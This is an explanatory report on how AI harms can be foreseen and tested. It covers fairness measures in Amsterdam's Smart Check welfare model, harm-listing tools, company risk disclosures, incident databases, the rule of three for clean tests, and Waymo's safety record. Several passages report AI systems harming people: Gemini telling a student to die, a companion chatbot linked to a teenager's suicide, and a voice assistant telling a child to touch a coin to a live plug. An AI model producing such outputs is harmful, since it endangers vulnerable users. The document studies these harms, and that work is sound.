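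### Conflicting measures of fairness

Whether the first model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants depends partly on the measure. It flagged 34.58% of Dutch applicants and 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants. It wrongly flagged 13.70% of all Dutch applicants and 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants. The table converts these figures from Lighthouse Reports into numbers per 1,000 people in each group. "Blameless" applicants are those whose applications didn't need investigation. Their numbers are calculated from the false positive rates Lighthouse published.

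| Per 1,000 applicants in each group | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Blameless applicants | 530 | 403 |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

By most of these measures, the model favoured Dutch applicants. It flagged fewer of them, and a blameless Dutch applicant was much less likely to be investigated than a blameless non-Dutch one. But the false discovery rate, the share of flags that were wrong, was higher for Dutch applicants. The model was wrong about 137 of the 346 Dutch applicants it flagged (40%) and 177 of the 530 non-Dutch applicants it flagged (33%). An official who wanted flags to be equally reliable for both groups would have concluded that the model was too hard on Dutch applicants.

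The city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that was wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought using the false discovery rate would focus too narrowly on efficiency.

That choice is reasonable, but it can leave blameless people in one group more likely to be flagged than those in another. If the city had reduced the number of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged from 177 to 137 and changed nothing else, the model would have been perfectly fair by the city's measure. But there were only 403 blameless non-Dutch applicants, compared with 530 blameless Dutch ones, so a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a blameless Dutch applicant.

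All these figures also depend on past judgements of which applications needed investigation. If investigators were too quick to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, more than 403 of those applicants were blameless, and every comparison that uses the 403 figure is inaccurate.

Lighthouse Reports writes that when groups differ in how often they need investigation, reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. The mathematical result behind this claim is narrower. It follows from an equation that holds for any group:

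false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × d/(1 − d) × c

Here p is the share of the group's applications that need investigation, d is the false discovery rate, and c is the share of the applications needing investigation that the model flags. The model makes p × c correct flags per application. There are d/(1 − d) wrong flags for each correct one, so multiplying p × c by d/(1 − d) gives the wrong flags per application. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share of applications that don't need investigation, gives the false positive rate.

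If p differs between two groups while d and c are the same, their false positive rates must differ. So a model that gets some flags right and some wrong can't give two groups with different p the same false discovery rate, false positive rate and catch rate. It can equalize two of the three, and it can sometimes reduce several gaps at once.

If a model used on Amsterdam's applicants were wrong in a third of its flags for both groups and flagged 26% of blameless applicants in both, the equation would require it to catch about 58% of the Dutch applications that need investigation but only 35% of the non-Dutch ones. The first model caught 44% and 59%, respectively. This model would close the gaps in the false discovery rate and the false positive rate. It would also narrow the gap in the share flagged from 18 percentage points to 10, with Dutch applicants now flagged more often. But it would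 miss many more errors by non-Dutch applicants. Such a model might be hard to build, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

Someone still has to decide which gap to accept, and a statistician can't calculate the answer. IJmker thought that questions such as "What is bias?" belonged to politics and that nobody could put them "into a checkbox". In Amsterdam, officials chose the measure. That choice determines who gets wrongly investigated, which is one of the best arguments for giving affected people real power. But they would need time and help to understand the options, and Birhane and colleagues warn that learning enough to take part is itself a burden.

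### Two readings of the outcome

Supporters of testing can reasonably count Smart Check as a success. The city decided what the model had to achieve, tried it on a limited number of people, found that it might discriminate, and stopped. Employees checked each flag before an investigation began. The childcare benefit scandal, by contrast, lasted six years. Advocates of limited release can also point out that the reversed bias appeared only in live use, after the reweighted model had passed earlier tests. De Koning and others wanted about another year to improve the model.

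The council's supporters reply that the city could have stopped in March 2022, 20 months before Groot Wassink's announcement and two years before the city council's vote. Van der Vliet was not surprised by the result, because the risk of a discriminatory system was "precisely one of the reasons" her group had opposed the pilot. IJmker wondered whether the city could have spent the money on staff to talk to residents in person.

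The council was right about the risk of discrimination, though the bias in the end was against women and Dutch citizens, which most people would not have expected from the earlier scandals. Its proportionality argument is more important here because it never depended on the pilot. If it is wrong to score every applicant to catch the 3% who commit fraud, it would still be wrong with a perfectly fair model. De Zwart likewise questioned whether a city may use data about past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. The city spent years testing whether Smart Check worked without first deciding whether it wanted such a system.

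Groot Wassink ended the project because the city couldn't exclude bias "with certainty", a standard that no pilot could meet. Çapkurt, vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission, replies that some bias is always possible and that the question is how much is acceptable. The city could have debated that question with the Participation Council in 2021, before it had a model to defend.

Stopping Smart Check didn't end discrimination in the benefits system. Applications went back to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch citizens. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process", including its bias. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report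 on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

This partly confirms the fear that a veto can preserve a bad human process. But the evidence doesn't show that the caseworkers were worse than the model, which made the same kinds of mistakes in the pilot. Van der Vliet said her group had always considered the old process discriminatory too. A veto over new projects would not have helped the council change that process. To change it, the council would have needed the power to demand that the city run the same tests on the caseworkers as it ran on the algorithm.

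Amsterdam's city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. The municipality cited an evaluation that found the arrangement wasn't working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Its replacement, set up a year later under the *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025), can also only advise. The city's executive appoints the members and must expressly consider any advice that arrives on time. Former members of the Participation Council can't join, which the city says is meant to give other people a turn.

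## Whether harms can be named before a product exists

Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check suggests that a forecast can be right about the kind of harm but wrong about who will bear it. It can also miss how the harm will come about, which is what a designer most needs to know. "The chatbot may upset a pupil" gives a designer little to act on, but a designer can write a requirement from a warning that the homework chatbot might tell a pupil that an adult knows when no adult has yet opened the alert.

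People who disagree about whether harms are foreseeable often have different levels of detail in mind. There is fairly encouraging evidence that people can name the kinds of harm before a product exists, but much less evidence that they can predict harms in more detail.

### Software that lists harms

Several research teams have built software to help designers think of harms early. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) starts with a grid that pairs stakeholders, such as a job applicant or the applicant's family, with ways the AI could go wrong, such as rejecting someone qualified. For each pair, the software writes a short scene that begins by asking the reader to imagine being that stakeholder. People or a language model then complete the scene with a harmful consequence.

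The team collected 4,113 harms for five uses of AI, including hiring and medical diagnosis, from 98 online workers and GPT-3, an early language model. The workers and the model came up with similar numbers of distinct harms but different kinds, so using both gave a wider range. Nine professionals who reviewed the results found harms they thought they would have missed. They also noticed the drawback that the software replaces the work of thinking up harms with the work of reviewing them. With more than 800 harms to review per product, a product team could easily have the right warning on its list and never read it.

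In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) put a similar tool inside the program where people write instructions for a language model. Someone designing a translator would see a warning symbol, news stories about related failures, and a tree of possible uses, stakeholders and harms. They could edit the tree or add to it.

The team tried Farsight with 42 Google employees. Fourteen of them used both Farsight and a written guide, each for a different product, and finished with about four more harms on average when they used Farsight. Seven raters, who didn't know which tool each harm came from, scored the harms for likelihood and severity. Neither score differed significantly between the tools.

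The four extra harms are less impressive than they sound because Farsight generated many of the harms and participants only had to select them. The raters also barely agreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. With agreement this low, the ratings could fail to show a real difference in either direction.

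A better result is that, after using Farsight, participants working without help listed 2.4 more harms than they had at the start, while those who had used the written guide listed no more than before. So they probably learned something from the tool about where to look. But participants didn't always agree on what should count as a harm. One of the test products was a maths tutor, and Farsight suggested that pupils who didn't use it might feel left behind. Some participants thought this was important, while others denied that people could be harmed by not using a product.

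The newer tools rely less on free imagination. In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali kept the grid but gave people a fixed list of harms to choose from. They wrote 40 scenes about hiring and disease diagnosis, each pairing a stakeholder with a source of bias, such as training data that leave out part of the population. After a one-hour lecture, 251 students each read two scenes and picked up to two harms per scene. GPT-4 answered the same questions. The finished grid mostly shows the harms that at least half of the respondents chose.

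Fixed choices make the answers easy to compare, but nobody can pick a harm that isn't on the list. Tantalaki and colleagues left out social system harms, such as deeper inequality or damage to the environment, because these are hard to trace to a single design decision. That was reasonable for their experiment, but it excludes a whole class of harm from the answers.

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) works from past failures instead. The software compares a new product with 2,034 recorded incidents on features such as the technology, the users and the setting. It shows the five incidents that seem most relevant, with a scenario for how each might recur. In a test against a simpler method, a language model rated the RiskLens suggestions higher in 86.2% of comparisons. RiskLens had also learned what counts as relevant from a language model's ratings, although the researchers checked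 a sample of the judgements against human ones.

RiskLens also won 85.3% of comparisons on products from the 20 months after its training data ended. The judge was again rating how relevant the old incidents seemed, and nobody checked whether the newer products went on to fail in the same ways, so this result doesn't show whether RiskLens can predict failures. The researchers then added 13 features based on comments from 21 users, and the win rate rose to 91.4%. Some improvement was to be expected, because those comments had also shaped the new judging criteria.

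Other tools have similar gaps. In *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies*, researchers trained language models on news reports and graded the harms they suggested for coherence, structure, relevance and plausibility. *AI Mismatches* (2025) presents a way to reject risky ideas before development, but misuse and accidental privacy violations are outside its scope.

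A list of predicted harms can be long, plausible and relevant and still omit the harm that happens. To find out how often this occurs, someone would have to record predictions before launch and compare them with the harms the same products later caused. No published study appears to have done this for AI.

### Comparing warnings with recorded harms

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined about 460,000 model cards, the documents that developers publish with their models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 9,668 cards, about 2%, named any actual risk. Nearly 53,000 still contained the template's request to fill in the details. Many of the models are variants of existing ones, so their developers may have assumed that someone else had already considered the risks.

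The researchers sorted the risks that developers did name by type and compared them with risks from academic frameworks and with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI failures. The table shows what share of each source fell into each of five types of risk.

| Kind of risk | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
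| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Bias and technical failure made up 81% of the risks developers mentioned but 51% of the incidents. Developers wrote little about fraud and deception, probably because these depend on what other people decide to do with a model.

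Shares are a crude measure of foresight, though. One clear warning about fraud is enough, but its share falls if the developer repeats a warning about bias ten times. The model cards and the incidents also mostly concern different products. The vagueness of some warnings is more telling. One developer of a video-generation model listed the risk "outputs realistic faces". That ability makes deepfake scams possible, but the developer mentioned neither the scam nor the victim, so a designer couldn't turn the warning into a requirement.

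### What companies told their investors

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, came closer to testing individual companies by using dated documents. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must regularly describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, and investors can sue if a company misleads them. The researchers gathered 9,001 AI incidents and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and used language models to sort both into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they had a filing from before the incident and one from after.

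For half of these incidents (950), the company named the type of risk in neither its filing before the incident nor the one after. It named the type in both filings in 845 cases, only in the later one in 99, and only in the earlier one in seven.

Companies disclosed the relevant type of harm far more often for system failures than for social system harms. They disclosed it for 67% of system failures, which include false answers, unreliable software and security flaws, and for 62% they had done so before the incident. For social system harms, which include disinformation and the concentration of power, the figures were 2% and 1%.

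In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned of that type of risk in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but Alphabet didn't mention that type of risk in its filings before or after the incident.

Company filings are a poor guide to what designers had in mind, so they don't show that companies foresee technical failures well and social harms hardly at all. Lawyers and executives write filings for investors, and may leave out a harm they know about because it costs the company nothing. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of harm before only 8 of its 150 incidents, perhaps because one injured worker doesn't visibly affect the finances of a company that size.

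In all 950 of the study's undisclosed cases, the company still hadn't named the risk in its next filing after the harm had happened. If a company can omit a harm it has just caused, its earlier omission doesn't show that nobody had thought of the risk.

Filings can also make companies seem more foresighted than they were. Allmendinger and colleagues counted a match whenever a company had named the right type of risk, and almost half of the valid matches they checked relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. To measure how much a company could cover by luck, they took each company's incidents from a given year and randomly shuffled the risk types among them. After shuffling, the filings covered 54% of system failures in advance, compared with 62% in the real data, so a long, general list of risks would have achieved much of the apparent foresight about these failures.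 The filings covered 29% of social system harms after shuffling but only 1% in the real data, so luck doesn't explain why they missed so many.

The share of incidents that companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. After ChatGPT's release, companies began to name many types of risk at about the same time, which looks more like a change in legal habits than the result of hundreds of teams studying their own products.

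The sample also excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. It underrepresents malicious use, which made up 43% of all recorded incidents but only 8% of those the researchers could match, largely because many reports of scams and deepfakes don't identify the company behind the AI.

The near-total silence about social harms still shows which harms a company has little reason to write down. Someone who suffers discrimination can complain or sue, but no particular person has a similar claim when a country's supply of news gets worse. If the homework chatbot gradually made a whole year group write in the same style, no single pupil would have much of a claim, and the company might never check whether it was happening.

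### Three incidents involving children

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, studied 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. They classified each incident by its main failure, the one closest to the harm. Harm appeared most often alongside failures in how people deployed, governed or misused a system, rather than defects in the model itself.

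Two researchers coded the incidents separately before resolving their disagreements. In a sample of 150, their agreement was 0.73 on the kind of harm and 0.67 on the failure, where 1 is perfect agreement. The second figure is barely high enough to support tentative conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues call their findings about failures provisional. The coders struggled most with distinctions such as improper versus malicious use. Confusing those two changes the ranking of failures, but neither is a model defect, so the broad contrast with model defects is probably more reliable than the ranking.

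The rule of choosing the closest failure may matter more. When a boy uses a picture from an app to humiliate a classmate, the coders record misuse, even if the app's maker could have blocked it. The totals therefore probably understate how many incidents a designer could have prevented.

Jiao and colleagues describe a 2023 case in which students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial "nudification" app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images. The images then spread through group chats. The girls had never used the app, so an age check or a warning screen would have protected them only if it stopped the students who did. The app would have protected them better by refusing to make nude images of anyone who hadn't consented.

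People could have foreseen this harm without special software. The app was built to undress people in photographs, and anyone who asked whose photographs a teenager has on his phone would have thought of his classmates.

The second case is about harm that builds up over time. A 14-year-old talked for months to a character on Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, and died by suicide in 2024. Jiao and colleagues note that the service had no way to direct him to crisis help when he showed signs of self-harm, and that it let a minor have emotionally intimate conversations. News reports can't establish how much the chatbot contributed to his death. But a relationship can do harm even if no single message breaks a rule, so tests on single replies could easily miss that harm.

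Part of this was foreseeable. A company that offers companionship to teenagers should expect some of them to mention suicide, and can plan a response before launch. Gradual dependence is harder to predict. The mother in the homework example could name that worry, but she couldn't have said which children would become dependent, after how many weeks, or what the early signs would be. Learning this would require observing real use over time, which is a reason for a small, closely monitored release.

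In the third case, from 2025, an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Any detector sometimes raises a false alarm, but the procedure that turned an alert into an armed response made this one dangerous.

The maker could have predicted false alarms, though not the crisps, and asked each school what would happen after one. A hazard analysis like STPA prompts that question, because its diagram of who acts on what information would include the police. The homework chatbot has a similar weakness. If a school with nobody on duty at night sends the chatbot's distress alerts to the police, officers could turn up at the home of a pupil who was writing a horror story. The company can ask about the school's procedures before it signs a contract, even though it doesn't control them.

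These three cases show different ways a test of the model can miss harm. Jiao and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common each way is.

### What incident records leave out

Most of this evidence depends on databases built from news reports. The founders of the AI Incident Database were inspired by aviation, where investigators publish detailed findings after a crash, but AI has few such investigators. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyses 962 incidents in the database and explains that news reports usually lack the technical detail a developer would need to avoid the same mistake. Since 2023 the editors have recorded public replies from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents had one. Outsiders can therefore rarely tell whether a company had foreseen the harm, tested for it, or decided to accept it.

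Counts of incidents are also easy to misread. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) cite 149 incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, and see a widening gap between how fast companies release AI and how well anyone can check it. They may be right, but the counts alone can't establish it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a count mixes how readily people report harm, how much they use AI, and how often that use causes harm. If use triples while harm doubles, the total rises even though harm per use has fallen by a third.

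Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors in US conversations where people sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked how often a chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in 2024 and in 2025.

The AI Incident Database alone was not enough to answer that question. It had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Six of the twelve concerned individual people, three reported safety tests, and three described larger groups. Those entries represent between about 10,000 and 110,000 harmful conversations, depending on how one reads them.

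News reports also favour sudden, dramatic events, especially those that journalists cover in English. Newspapers won't report that a pupil has slowly stopped seeing her friends. The small share of recorded incidents that involve social or economic harm may therefore reflect what journalists can report more than what AI does, so it is weak evidence that researchers worry too much about such harm.

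### Harms that people foresaw and didn't prevent

Designers can foresee many harms in enough detail to test for them. Wrong answers, cheating and cruel poems about classmates are obvious risks of a homework chatbot. Designers can also foresee false alarms and their consequences once someone draws the diagram. Other harms are obvious only from another person's position. In December 2021 a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. Williams and Scurrell argue that testing teams consist mostly of technically trained adults, who look for failures they can imagine encountering personally. An adult would probably have ignored the suggestion, so a team of adults might not think to test for it.

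A company can foresee that users may become dependent on a product or lose skills, but not how large these harms will be or when they will appear. Advocates of limited release therefore have a strong case for these harms, but a weaker one for harms that a company could have named in a few hours.

Harms look obvious in hindsight, so claims that they could have been named beforehand need some caution. Most of the 4,113 entries that Buçinca and colleagues collected are plausible, but nobody knows how many have happened, and a designer who treated every entry as a forecast would never launch a product.

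Even so, a lack of imagination doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Before building Farsight, Wang and colleagues interviewed ten Google employees who wrote instructions for AI models. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually considered harms while writing them, but none of the six without it did. Those six could presumably have thought of some harms if asked.

Naming a risk often changes little. Tesla had warned investors about the relevant type of risk before 93% of its recorded incidents, many of them accidents involving its driver-assistance features. The warnings weren't enough to prevent these incidents, though Tesla may have taken other steps to prevent them. Across companies, when a risk that a company had already disclosed led to an incident, the company left its wording unchanged 45% of the time and revised it only in general terms another 44% of the time.

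Companies did sometimes act. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement, and the driverless-car company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to pressure from courts, regulators or the press, not to disclosure. A good stakeholder map may also fail to change a product if nobody is accountable for the entries the team ignores.

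### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could test whether teams can predict harms by studying, say, 300 AI products, starting a few months before launch. For each product, a team would list up to 20 harms, stating who would suffer each one, how, and the probability that it would happen within two years. The list needs a limit because a team with 800 guesses would catch most harms even if it were bad at predicting them. Some teams would interview the people affected, some would use software like RiskLens, and some would work for only an hour with no aids.

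Investigators who hadn't seen the forecasts would then follow every product in the same way. Because the news ignores most small products, they would have to survey users and people like the classmate in the chatbot's memory. They would report all the harms they found, including those nobody had listed, and how many were on the team's list.

The researchers could use the probabilities to score the teams more strictly. They would count each outcome as 1 if the harm happened and 0 if it didn't, then square the difference between that number and the forecast probability. A team that gave a harm a 30% chance would score 0.49 if it happened and 0.09 if it didn't, and the team with the lowest average would win. Every team should also have to beat a standard list that gives the same harms and the same probabilities for all 300 products. A team that couldn't beat this list would have no useful knowledge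 of the individual products beyond what it knew about AI in general.

Forecasts of harm are hard to check because a company may act on a forecast and prevent the harm. If a team predicts that a chatbot will reveal pupils' secrets and the company then fixes the chatbot's memory, the forecast looks wrong. Researchers could address this by showing forecasts to a random half of the companies and withholding them from the rest. They could then measure accuracy with the withheld forecasts, and compare harm in the two halves to see whether sharing forecasts reduces it.

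Even 300 products might be too few for rarer harms. If one product in 20 caused a particular kind of harm, the study would include about 15 cases. The researchers also couldn't ethically seal a warning that a child might die. They would have to pass it on at once, so the study would be least informative about the most serious harms. For those, the best evidence might come from lawsuits in which courts make companies hand over what their designers wrote before launch.

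## How much a clean test result can rule out

A test for a particular harm may find no failures either because the product is safe in that respect or because it fails so rarely that the testers happened to miss it. The larger the test, the rarer a failure has to be to go undetected. The arithmetic is the same whether the testers count pupils, conversations or miles of driving.

### The chance of seeing a problem

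Suppose a confusing button trips up a share p of pupils. A pupil picked at random gets past it with probability 1 − p. If one pupil's result doesn't affect another's, n pupils all get past it with probability (1 − p)^n. The testers therefore see the problem at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

| People tested (n) | Share of people the problem affects (p) | Chance that testers see it |
|---|---|---|
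| 5 | 31% | 84% |
| 15 | 10% | 79% |
| 15 | 1% | 14% |
| 230 | 1% | 90% |

The FDA recommends groups of at least 15 people for human factors validation. A group of 15 will probably expose a problem that affects one pupil in ten, but will usually miss one that affects one pupil in a hundred. If 20,000 pupils used the homework chatbot, the rarer problem would affect 200 of them.

Many designers have learned that five test users are enough. The usual support for this is *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (1993), in which Nielsen and Landauer analysed five studies of user tests and six of evaluators inspecting a design. On average, one person found about 31% of the problems, so five people would find 84%.

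Nielsen and Landauer weighed the cost of each extra test user against the value of the problems found, and estimated that the best number was 7 for a small project, 15 for a medium-large one and 20 for a very large one. Nielsen had earlier recommended about five for teams with little money. Small tests also make sense halfway through a project, when the team will fix the design and test it again, but that doesn't justify testing with five people just before launch.

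The 31% was also an average of results ranging from 12% to 58%. The lowest figure came from a test of an office software package, where five people would have found only 47% of the problems. Fifteen people found 145 problems, and 76 of these each came up with only one person, so further testing would probably have found more.

Averaging across problems can also overstate how much a test finds. If half of a product's problems affect 60% of users and the other half affect 2%, the average is still 31%, but five people would find 99% of the common problems and 10% of the rare ones, or about 54% overall. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* therefore limits the claim to problems that affect at least 31% of users on a given set of tasks. It adds that the formula doesn't suit open-ended tasks, which make up most of the use of a chatbot that lets pupils type anything.

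### The rule of three

The same formula can also show what a clean result leaves open. If a chatbot fails in a share p of conversations, it passes n test conversations in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians usually look for the p that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

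p ≈ 3/n

After n trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to the homework chatbot, assuming that pupils hold 200,000 conversations a week.

| Clean test conversations | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 600 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 60 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 6 |
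| 600,000 | 0.0005% | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit, not a best guess, and the chatbot may never fail. But a company whose only evidence is 1,000 clean conversations can't rule out 600 failures a week. A chatbot that failed in 200 conversations a week would pass the same test 37% of the time.

When a product passes a test with a few failures, its true failure rate could be higher than a clean result would allow. The chatbot company's test of 500 goodbyes permits two bad replies. If the chatbot passes with exactly two, the upper bound on its rate of bad replies is about 1.3%, or one goodbye in 80.

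### How the assumptions break

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, that the test conversations resemble real ones, and that testers recognise every failure.

A tester who needs 1,000 messages may write 20 and ask a language model to reword each one 50 times. If the chatbot treats every rewording of a message the same way, the company has effectively run only 20 trials, and a clean result can't rule out a failure rate as high as about 14%. Sending one message 1,000 times measures only how often the chatbot fails on that message.

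Reusing a test causes a similar problem. In the earlier example, the chatbot passed all 1,000 messages about self-harm only after the company had fixed three failures. The second run confirms the repair, but it doesn't support an upper bound of 0.3%, because the company had adjusted the chatbot to pass that list. To support that bound, the company would need a clean result on 1,000 messages that nobody had used while making the repair.

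Test conversations also differ from real ones. Testers write in full sentences and stop after a few turns, while a pupil may return every night for months, or hand the phone to their mother, who needs help with a letter about housing. The company can make its tests more realistic by replaying real past conversations to a new model, a method called deployment simulation, but pupils will keep finding new uses. Earlier results also go out of date when the company changes the model.

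Reviewers can also miss failures. Nielsen and Landauer observed that a tester finds a problem only if a participant runs into it and the tester then notices. If reviewers catch half of the chatbot's bad replies, 1,000 apparently clean conversations are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.6%, or 1,200 failures a week. Reviewers may catch fewer than half for some harms, since a reply to a lonely pupil can read as kind and still discourage her from talking to anyone else. The company can check its reviewers by mixing known bad replies into the conversations they review and counting how many they catch.

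### Why aircraft engineers can't rely on testing alone

Software that flies an aircraft has to fail far less often than a chatbot. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to verify a typical requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this requirement would fail about once in ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

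Butler and Finelli then examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how quickly the failure rate falls, and extend the line. They tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% over six repairs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

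The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli showed that testers could run a system for 100 years without seeing two versions fail together, and overestimate its reliability several hundredfold by concluding that the versions fail independently.

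Suppose a homework chatbot company's model misses one message about self-harm in 1,000, and a separate filter also misses one in 1,000. The company could easily make the mistake of multiplying the two rates and expecting the pair to miss only one in a million. But if both miss the same new slang, the pair could miss as many as one in 1,000, in which case the filter would add nothing.

Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive few inputs in real use and that testers can run much faster than real time, since testing can establish very low failure rates for these. A chatbot comes closer to this than a flight computer does, because a company can run thousands of test conversations at once. To show that the homework chatbot fails no more than once a year, the company would need about 31 million conversations without a failure. People couldn't write or read that many. Language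 models could, but a model that grades the chatbot may well have the same weaknesses and miss its mistakes.

### Driverless cars

The rule of three also applies to testing driverless cars. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than this. That distance is 3 divided by the 2013 death rate per mile. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover it.

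That is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far cars that really were 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive to demonstrate it. They would need 11 billion miles for deaths, or about 500 years for the same fleet, and 161 million miles for injuries, which are much more common. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive enough test miles before release, and recommended other test methods, pilot studies, and rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives.

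Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has since driven about that far, reporting more than 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, it reports 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do is strong. Based on the differences Waymo publishes, its cars appear to have been in about 185 injury crashes, when human drivers would have had about 1,026. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the figures are about 3 and 58. Three is a small number, but even if bad luck had made it nine, the reduction would still be 84%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group, found that Waymo's cars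 had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles applies only to a record with no deaths. Waymo's 270 million miles come close to that distance, but its record includes deaths. In *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, Reyes (2026), a Texas lawyer, counts three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars through August 2026 and says that the cars' part in causing them remains unproven.

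The first crash was in San Francisco in January 2025. A Tesla travelling at about 95 miles an hour hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and one person died, according to the incident tracker Humanoid Liability. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that, the company said, was letting a pedestrian cross. Another vehicle then hit the motorcyclist and drove off, and he died (Boing Boing, 2025). The third crash was in Dallas in August 2026, after the period covered by Waymo's published mileage. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that Waymo was not to blame.

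If that list is complete, two people died in crashes involving Waymo cars during the 270 million miles. At the 2013 rate for all US traffic, the expected number is about three. With two deaths, the 95% upper bound is 2.3 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate, but the true rate could also be far below the human one. The comparison makes Waymo look somewhat worse than it should, because the national rate counts a death once however many vehicles are in the crash. By these accounts, leaving out crashes that Waymo didn't cause would bring its total to zero, but then the human rate should also leave out drivers who weren't at fault. On deaths alone, we can't yet tell whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. The low number of serious injuries is a better reason to expect that they are.

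The average also hides situations that the cars handle badly. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a California freeway. Another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from freeways (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It said that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions.

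Waymo had already paused its freeway service in May after similar incidents, then made changes and gradually resumed service from late July, but the changes evidently didn't work well enough. Waymo had offered freeway rides in California only since November 2025, so most of its 270 million miles provide little evidence of how its cars respond to a closed freeway lane. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles.

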